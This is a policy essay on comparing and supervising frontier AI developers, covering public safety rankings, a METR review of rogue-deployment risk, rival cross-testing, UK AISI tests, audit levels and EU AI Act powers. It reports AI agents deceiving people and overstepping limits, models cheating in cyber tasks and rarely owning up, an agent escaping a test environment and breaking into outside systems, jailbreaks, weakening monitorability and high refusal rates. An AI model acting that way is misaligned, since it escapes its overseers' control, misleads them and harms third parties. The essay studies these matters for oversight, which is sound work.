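After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. The institute does not publish the ratings, but at a private annual meeting it tells chief executives how their plants compare. A poor rating may also cost a company money, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account.

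Over the next two decades, US plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns, and their workers received lower doses of radiation. The ratings may well have contributed, since few executives want their peers to know they run the worst plant. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, companies improved their control rooms and training, and operators gained experience with their reactors. Later, electricity market reforms gave many owners more to gain from keeping their plants running. Every US nuclear operator belonged to the institute, so there were no unrated plants for comparison. Fewer shutdowns are also only an indirect sign that a serious accident has become less likely.

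During the 1980s the institute repeatedly criticised Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but embarrassment did not get its managers to fix the problems. In 1987 the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then put pressure on the company's board, and senior executives left the following year. Peer pressure seems to have worked better once a regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

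AI developers would have less reason than nuclear companies to put pressure on one another. In the 1980s, most nuclear plants belonged to regional monopolies. These companies lost no customers when a distant plant did well, but an accident at one plant could hurt them all. An accident at one AI developer might also bring stricter rules for all of them, but AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Each might be glad to learn that a rival had weak security and have little interest in helping to fix it.

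## Comparisons of AI developers based on what they publish

Private groups cannot make AI developers answer questions, but since 2023 several have compared the companies using public documents. Some have done this often enough to show how the companies' positions change. If comparing developers exposes laggards or spreads good practice even when reviewers lack a supervisor's powers, these comparisons should show some sign of it.

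### What safety frameworks contain

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has made the simplest comparison. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it checked the safety frameworks of twelve companies for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, accountability measures and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, and without this a dangerous model might pass the tests.

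METR gives no scores, but a count of the elements in its comparison shows that six companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Elon Musk's xAI has six, and the Canadian company Cohere has four. When METR first made the comparison, in August 2024, it had only three frameworks to study, and all of them used capability thresholds. More companies now have frameworks, but some of the newer ones lack the parts that would constrain a company most.

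A checklist also gives a vague promise the same credit as a detailed one. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scored the same twelve frameworks in more depth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores from 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention to 100 per cent on one it meets in an exemplary way. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers divided the initial scoring by subject, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies, an arrangement close to the Federal Reserve's use of a common team.

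Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The six companies with all nine of METR's elements also took the top six places, although Microsoft tied with Amazon for sixth. But Anthropic scored almost twice as high as Microsoft, a difference that a supervisor who only checked whether the elements were present would have missed.

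Stelling and colleagues also calculated how an imaginary company would score if it copied the best-scoring company on each criterion. It would score 51 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance, where the median is 20, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers. On analysing risk it would score only 28 per cent, against a median of 17. Companies have little good practice to copy in this area, and all of them scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. A supervisor could use the same calculation to decide whether to spread an existing practice or ask somebody to develop a better one.

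The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not mean that it does a third of what is reasonable. SaferAI also helped G42 to write the framework that came third, a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose. The ranking had hardly changed since SaferAI's July 2025 edition, in which Anthropic scored 35 per cent, Meta 22 and xAI 18. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

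### Grading the whole company

Two other comparisons go beyond safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing and plans for controlling much more capable systems. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. It used companies' documents, benchmark results, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies against absolute standards in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area.

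Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The French company Mistral, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and xAI all failed, and Mistral scored lowest with 0.33. No company received more than a D+ for its plans to control future systems.

Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Changes over the full year were less dramatic. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, almost the same as its score a year later. Of the seven companies in both summer editions, only xAI scored lower in 2026 (0.65, down from 1.23). DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within the year, which suggests that small changes mean little. The Institute has also changed some of its indicators and reviewers.

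Like bank examiners, the experts may weight the same issues differently. The Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a gap between two companies is larger than the disagreement among the experts. The panel may also lean in one direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several members are prominent advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. A company could also run its models safely and still do badly on two of the indicators: whether it has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and whether it answered the Institute's own survey.

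The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower purpose than the AI Safety Index but covers more companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information a company disclosed. The indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Readers do not know how much the scorers disagreed for the AI Safety Index. The two researchers settled their disagreements by discussion, then sent each company its draft scores so that it could reply.

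IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop alone does not prove that companies became more secretive, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and many of the others became stricter. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

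Even information that companies publish can be hard to find. For the six companies that did not submit a report, Wan and colleagues searched public sources by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found more relevant information than the researchers on an average of 13 indicators per company, and less on an average of 8. Someone who relied on either search alone could have marked a company down for not disclosing something it had published.

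### Whether the rankings agree

Five large developers appear in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study. They also appear in a third ranking, by AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that Zach Stein-Perlman runs.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
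| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |

The order in the first two columns is the same except that Google DeepMind and Meta are swapped, and they are only one percentage point apart in SaferAI's scores. Two unrelated rankings of five companies would match this closely only about once in 24 times. Anthropic is first and xAI is last in all three columns.

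The rankings are not independent. The Institute's experts grade safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and the Institute also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. All three groups read many of the same documents. Their agreement shows that different people reach similar conclusions from what the companies publish, but those conclusions could all be wrong in the same way.

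The rankings disagree most about Meta. It scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, but less than a quarter as high in AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's uses more wording that lets the company decide later. Other rankings also count safety research and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests they have run on it, so Meta's standing depends on which practices are compared.

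The transparency index ranks some, but not all, of the same companies lowest. It puts xAI and Mistral in its bottom group, but DeepSeek, which failed the AI Safety Index, is in the middle group with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek can disclose a fair amount about how it builds its models while doing little to test whether they are dangerous. The rankings identify companies that are weak in almost every area more reliably than they order the rest.

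A company can also avoid some rankings by publishing nothing. SaferAI and METR studied only companies with frameworks. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, but neither had done so by December 2025, so SaferAI did not score them. Cohere published a thin framework and came last. In a compulsory review, a supervisor could put the same questions to all three companies.

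Mistral disputes its place in the AI Safety Index. It told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some force, since a test of the model alone misses any controls that customers add, and a company can do little to stop people from removing safeguards once it has released the weights. But customers may also choose not to add controls, and a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework.

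Mistral's transparency score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025. Open weights do not explain the low score, because the Mistral model in the 2025 index was available only through the company's own service. IBM scored 95 with a model whose weights it had released.

### Whether low scorers changed

The clearest evidence that a ranking changed companies' behaviour comes from the transparency index. For the 2024 edition, its researchers asked companies to submit reports that addressed every indicator, and 14 did, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so the disclosures are hard to attribute to anything else. In 2025, after seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their information on an average of 18.9 indicators and gained almost 10 points. Part of that gain came from clearing up misunderstandings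 rather than disclosing new information.

The effect may not last. Only seven companies submitted reports in 2025, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, public rankings might push a few low-scoring companies to improve but have little effect on the leaders.

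It is harder to show that rankings have improved safety itself. The most promising case is Meta, which received an F in the first AI Safety Index, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and a D+ in 2026, when the Institute praised its framework for giving more detail on identifying risks. But Meta had also promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and new laws in California and the European Union were about to require more from all large developers. The Institute itself connects the fuller frameworks from Meta and four other companies with the approaching legal deadlines. Without similar unranked companies for comparison, there is no good way to separate the effect of the rankings from that of the promise and the laws.

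xAI moved in the opposite direction. In 2026 it failed to answer the Institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell to F. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection that covers nine developers, includes cards for new models from xAI and DeepSeek dated August 2026, the month after both companies failed the index. Developers usually publish such documents when they release a model, so the timing is weak evidence that the grades had any effect.

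Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark has an interest in thinking so and gave no example of a changed decision. Like the transparency index, the Institute's index has most clearly affected what companies say. More than half the companies answered the 2026 survey, whereas Tegmark recalls little or no interest at first. The index probably caused them to provide those answers, since the questionnaire is the Institute's own.

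Some of the highest scorers have loosened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach specified dangers. Some of the revised commitments depend on what competitors do. One of the Institute's experts thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

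These four companies nevertheless hold the top four places. As the theory of yardstick competition predicts, companies that loosen their standards together need not fall in the rankings relative to one another. Absolute grades offer some protection because all four companies' grades could have fallen, but only OpenAI's overall grade did. METR's checklist would be even less likely to reveal the change, because a framework can still contain conditions for halting development after the company has made them easier to avoid.

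### What companies say and what they do

All these comparisons measure a mixture of what a company does and what it tells the public. The earlier model of an examiner's score can include this by adding a term, d, for the effect of disclosure:

y = θ + q + d + e

Here θ is again strictness, q quality and e error. Subtracting one company's score from another's removes the strictness but not the disclosure:

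y₁ − y₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (d₁ − d₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Suppose one company deserves a 70 for security but loses 30 points because it publishes so little, while a second deserves a 50 and loses none because it explains everything. The published scores would be 40 and 50, so the company with better security would look worse. More experts on the panel would reduce the error but not correct the order, because they would all read the same documents.

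The transparency index is designed to measure disclosure. One of its indicators is whether a developer discloses its measures against theft of model weights. A company could earn the point by describing poor measures. A company with excellent measures could lose the point by keeping them secret, which can be reasonable because a detailed description might help a thief.

SaferAI's study shows most clearly how a company's commitments can differ from its practice. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4's results in cyber evaluations exceeded those draft thresholds. xAI still received the second-highest score of the twelve companies for risk modelling, because Stelling and colleagues take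 each framework at face value. They acknowledge that this can overrate a company that makes detailed commitments and does not keep them.

Outsiders could spot this lapse because xAI had promised to publish a document and it was missing. British lawmakers similarly criticized Google for being late with the model card for Gemini 2.5. If a company promised that only 80 employees could copy its model weights, but 700 could, there would be no missing document to alert the public.

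Companies can also do more than they promise. In 2022, Anthropic described searching for unfamiliar dangers through open-ended attacks on its own models. The version of its framework that SaferAI scored did not commit it to this, so Stelling and colleagues did not know whether the practice had continued or was a single experiment. No company scored above 10 per cent on finding unknown kinds of risk, but one or more may have been looking for them without saying so.

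The Institute tries not to rely only on companies' own accounts, so it also uses press reports and lawsuits. For example, its experts gave Meta some credit for its whistleblowing policy but marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. This is better than grading the policy alone. But journalists cover some companies more closely than others, and the experts disagreed about what to do when there was no news. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

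Comparisons based on published information are weakest for the practices that matter most in a review of frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Evaluations are easier to compare because the leading developers publish many of their methods and results, but the Institute still has to assume that official reports are truthful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) finds that other attempts to score AI companies are also limited because outsiders cannot see enough of what happens inside the companies.

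Comparing companies on what they publish can discourage candour, as internal deployment shows. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Institute how outside testing fitted in with its staff's use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before such use begins. The advice is sensible, but the other eight companies may do the same or worse, and they avoided this criticism by saying less.

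## Comparisons of AI developers based on inside access or shared tests

In early 2026, the outside evaluator METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the same question about each company's internal use of AI. METR had based its earlier checklist of safety frameworks on published documents, but this time it had access to non-public models and information. This appears to be the closest any published exercise has come to a horizontal review of internal deployment.

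### One question at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could escape the control of the companies that use them. METR defined a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether agents in use between 16 February and 16 March were capable of starting one, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

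Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also shared unpublished information about how their staff used AI, how they monitored it and how fast their models were improving. METR ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's systems. It also collected incidents of agents misbehaving, some of which the companies had reported privately.

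METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, though it varied in quality and could fail.

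METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

Nobody could have reached these conclusions from published documents alone. A horizontal review should produce findings like these, because they describe a danger common to several companies. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so the public knows that monitoring varied in quality but not which company's was worst. METR wrote a private report for each company, but unless those reports included the comparison, a company with poor monitoring may not know that it is behind the others.

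One of METR's researchers also spent some weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents, and found weaknesses. A member of Anthropic's staff had proposed the idea separately from the main exercise. METR hoped to arrange similar work elsewhere, but in this exercise it tested only Anthropic's monitors in this way. If METR had ranked the four companies' monitoring, Anthropic might have ranked lower because it had allowed the closest inspection.

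### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic hoped to help "establish production-ready best practices" for such testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards because these would have interfered with the tests.

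OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, and neither company's models did better on every test. The Claude models were best at following their standing instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were generally worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

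On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up. Which is worse depends on the user; a doctor, for example, might prefer the refusals. Even perfectly accurate results would therefore not have been enough to rank Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic thought o3 behaved most robustly, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

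OpenAI warned that these were not exact comparisons. In one set of tests, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. This method can make two equally safe models look different. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10 per cent of all possible attacks, but their weaknesses are unrelated. If A's developer collects 100 attacks that worked on A and tries them on B, A fails all 100 and B fails about ten. If the developer then trains A to resist those 100 attacks, A may pass them all and look safer than B, even if it is as vulnerable as before to every other attack.

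In the earlier model of an examiner's score, a test's strictness cancels when two firms take the same test, but here it doesn't, because the test is harder for one firm's model than for the other's. Testing in both directions could correct some of this if each company wrote a test of the same weakness from attacks on its own models, and both ran both tests. The two biases would then point in opposite directions and largely cancel in the average. But OpenAI used its existing tests with few changes, so the exercise could not provide this correction. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes, and once OpenAI had allowed for them, Claude did about as well as o3 in one jailbreak test.

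The exercise may have been more useful for spreading testing methods. OpenAI said Anthropic's tests of less conventional situations, such as whistleblowing, were valuable because they went beyond what it usually measured. There is less reason to think that the exercise made OpenAI's models safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved on several weaknesses Anthropic found, but it had released GPT-5 before the results came out and described those weaknesses as existing priorities.

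### One government tester, many models

A government can give every company's models the same test without competing with any of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has done more of this testing in public than anyone else. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI tests models before and after release, and companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

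One set of results resembles a small horizontal review, with a single team testing models from two developers. AISI gave five models tasks in which they had to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text, and counted how often they cheated by going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules banned. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6 per cent. Among Anthropic's, Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

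OpenAI's models together cheated in about 12.7 per cent of runs and Anthropic's in about 8.4 per cent. If every run were independent, that gap would be more than three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. But runs on the same task probably resemble one another, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus is only a little over one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

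The more worrying result is that all five models cheated, regardless of ranking, and when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Neither company could have learned from testing only its own models that the other had the same problem.

AISI does not always name the companies whose models it tests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards were improving but still varied across companies, and it does not name those with weaker protection. AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for bypassing a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

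Developers increasingly use monitors, often other AI models, to stop an agent before it does harm. A monitor may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In December 2026, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. METR had thought in the spring that monitoring was likely to work, partly because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Part of its assessment may therefore have become less reliable within a year, which is a good reason to repeat such reviews often.

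AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) attributes these findings to AISI's tests of models before their release. A tester with access only to public versions would have noticed the trend later, and might never have seen models that companies kept for their own use.

Scores from the same tester may not stay comparable over time. In August 2026, after an incident at OpenAI the previous month, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people beyond the limits of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute restricted internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design before resuming most of them around the start of October. These precautions were necessary, but if a newer model cheats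 less under them than an older model did before, it may have had fewer opportunities to cheat.

### Testing a model and examining a company

These tests can show what a model does under certain conditions, but not how many employees can copy its weights or whether anyone tested it before staff began using it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that auditors should therefore examine the company as a whole.

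An accurate test can still give a false impression of a company. An auditor might test the public model while staff use a riskier internal version with wider permissions. The company might later connect the tested model to a new tool or loosen a filter, so that the result no longer applies. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat might still do harm as part of a larger system. The company might also protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, so a thief could take the model and run it without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

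To show how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The table simplifies their account.

| Level of assurance | Time and access | What an auditor could detect | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, selected documents and some interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models |
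| Moderate | At least several months; logs, computing records, incident reports and interviews across the company | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results; breaches of policy in the areas sampled | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
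| Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor checking who can copy a company's model weights, for example, might learn from the company's documents that its policy allows 80 people to do so. Interviews may reveal that engineers regularly lend one another their access. System records could show that 700 people had permission last month. The auditor would need continuous access to know whether the company complied with the 80-person limit after the visit.

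Brundage and colleagues consider limited assurance achievable now and recommend moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for limited assurance and $1 million or more for moderate assurance. Reviewing five companies at the moderate level might therefore cost about $5 million, a small sum compared with what these companies spend developing models. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year for each company, and the methods they need were not ready when the paper appeared in January 2026.

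By this standard, METR's exercise seems to fall between limited and moderate assurance. METR looked at whole companies and saw a good deal of private information, but the exercise covered about a month and relied on the companies' own descriptions of much of their practice. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic hardly fits the scale because it tested only released models.

A horizontal review would need roughly the same level of assurance at every company. If auditors spent six months examining one company's records and three weeks reading another's policies, they would probably find more problems at the first company, regardless of which was better run. Brundage and colleagues do not focus on this problem because they are mainly concerned with how much to trust a conclusion about one company.

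They would leave most auditing to private organisations under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Several of their co-authors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI models or companies and would probably get more work if developers took this advice. The concern about expertise is still reasonable. But if each company hired its own auditor, differences in the auditors' strictness would distort comparisons between the companies, as they do when different examiners visit each bank. Sharing an auditor would reduce that problem, but companies may fear that it will pass their secrets to competitors.

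### What a supervisor could add

All the exercises so far have depended on companies' cooperation. METR let any company withdraw silently until the company had approved the use of its private information, whereas a bank cannot leave a Federal Reserve review because it dislikes the preliminary findings. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry overall. xAI, which does badly in most public rankings, was not among the four. METR has since listed Amazon among the companies working with it to pilot risk assessments, so participation may be spreading.

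A company can also refuse testing by AISI. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it for testing. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to reports cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The reason, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure that US systems were secure first. By mid-October the US government had reportedly dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses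 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A comparison that depends on early access to American models can therefore lose several of its subjects at short notice, even when the companies are willing to take part.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for refusals, borrowed from financial auditing. If a company withholds access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion from the refusal. Refusing would then count against a company, but only if it had already agreed to an audit.

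A supervisor would also set the scope. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own tests. AISI designs its tests but can run them only on the models it can get access to. METR chose an important question about internal deployment, but worked out the process with the companies and relied on them for much of the evidence. If one of the four companies had objected to counting the people with access to the weights, METR could not have insisted, as a supervisor could.

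Voluntary reviews compare fairly well with bank supervision on public disclosure. The Federal Reserve now promises participating banks a comparison with their peers but keeps it from the public. METR, by contrast, published its overall conclusion, and its agreements gave the companies no right to approve that publication. The companies saw a draft a week beforehand, and METR made only minor changes in response.

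The companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR promised to flag a redaction only if METR judged it highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. It also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not central to its assessment. These choices are understandable, but each one left readers with less evidence about which company was furthest behind.

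AISI publishes some results by model, as it did for cheating, and withholds names in other cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the monitoring study, says that AISI did not disclose who developed one of the models. Anonymity may persuade a company to share a model early, but it also removes any public pressure on the company to improve.

None of these evaluators can require a company to fix anything, but they can have some influence. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. Such a revision would change what Anthropic published, but would not show that it had changed how it ran its models. AISI's tests may also have helped companies strengthen their safeguards, though the companies had their own reasons to do so.

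AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, and would rather help the industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards. Companies may be more open with AISI as a result, but a company that AISI tells about a dangerous weakness could decide not to fix it. METR could give each of the four companies a private report, but unlike the ECB, it could not set a deadline.

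## Who has the power to review several AI developers at once

METR's exercise went ahead because four companies agreed to take part. To review every frontier developer, including those unwilling to take part, an authority would need legal power to ask them all the same questions, inspect the basis for their answers, order fixes and tell the companies how they compare. No authority appears to have all of these powers over frontier AI, but the European Union comes closest. The United States has state laws on what developers must publish, a voluntary federal testing scheme and several competing proposals.

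### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies have extra duties if their models pose a "systemic risk", which broadly means the most powerful models. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand any information it needs to check whether a company complies. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

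The article does not prohibit the Commission from sending the same questionnaire to every developer, but each question must help it assess compliance. It could probably ask who can copy a company's model weights, because the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to meet their duties, covers security. It would have more trouble justifying questions about new practices that no rule mentions, although horizontal reviews can be most useful for examining those practices.

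The Commission has already questioned many companies at once. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Mätzler reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

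This may be the closest any government has come to a compulsory horizontal review of AI developers. But written answers alone can't show whether a company follows its own policies. The Commission also does not appear to have published a comparison or promised one to the companies.

Article 92 also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when a company's answers are insufficient or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground suits a horizontal review better, since the office would not first have to find each company's answers insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to be given access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers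 did, which should make it harder for the company to train its next model to pass the same test.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the past 12 months. This may count against the evaluators who know the companies best. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the experts before. Using the same team to review several developers would require appointing its members once for each developer, which could be difficult if the Commission treats earlier appointments as a problem.

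These powers are much weaker for examining a company than for testing a model. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 authorizes examiners to enter a developer's offices or interview its staff. If a company replied that 80 people could copy its weights, the Commission could demand the access logs, but it could not use these articles to send someone to ask engineers whether they share their access.

The Commission can require developers to fix problems. Under Article 93, it can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and it can restrict or withdraw a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of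 €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, about 80 times the penalty the ECB imposed on Crédit Agricole over climate risk. A recent law postponed other parts of the AI Act but did not change these powers.

The Act's reach is less certain. By mid-October the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. OpenAI's agent had escaped from a testing environment. If the Act does not cover what a model does before release, the Commission could compare how developers secure the models they sell, but not how their staff use unreleased ones.

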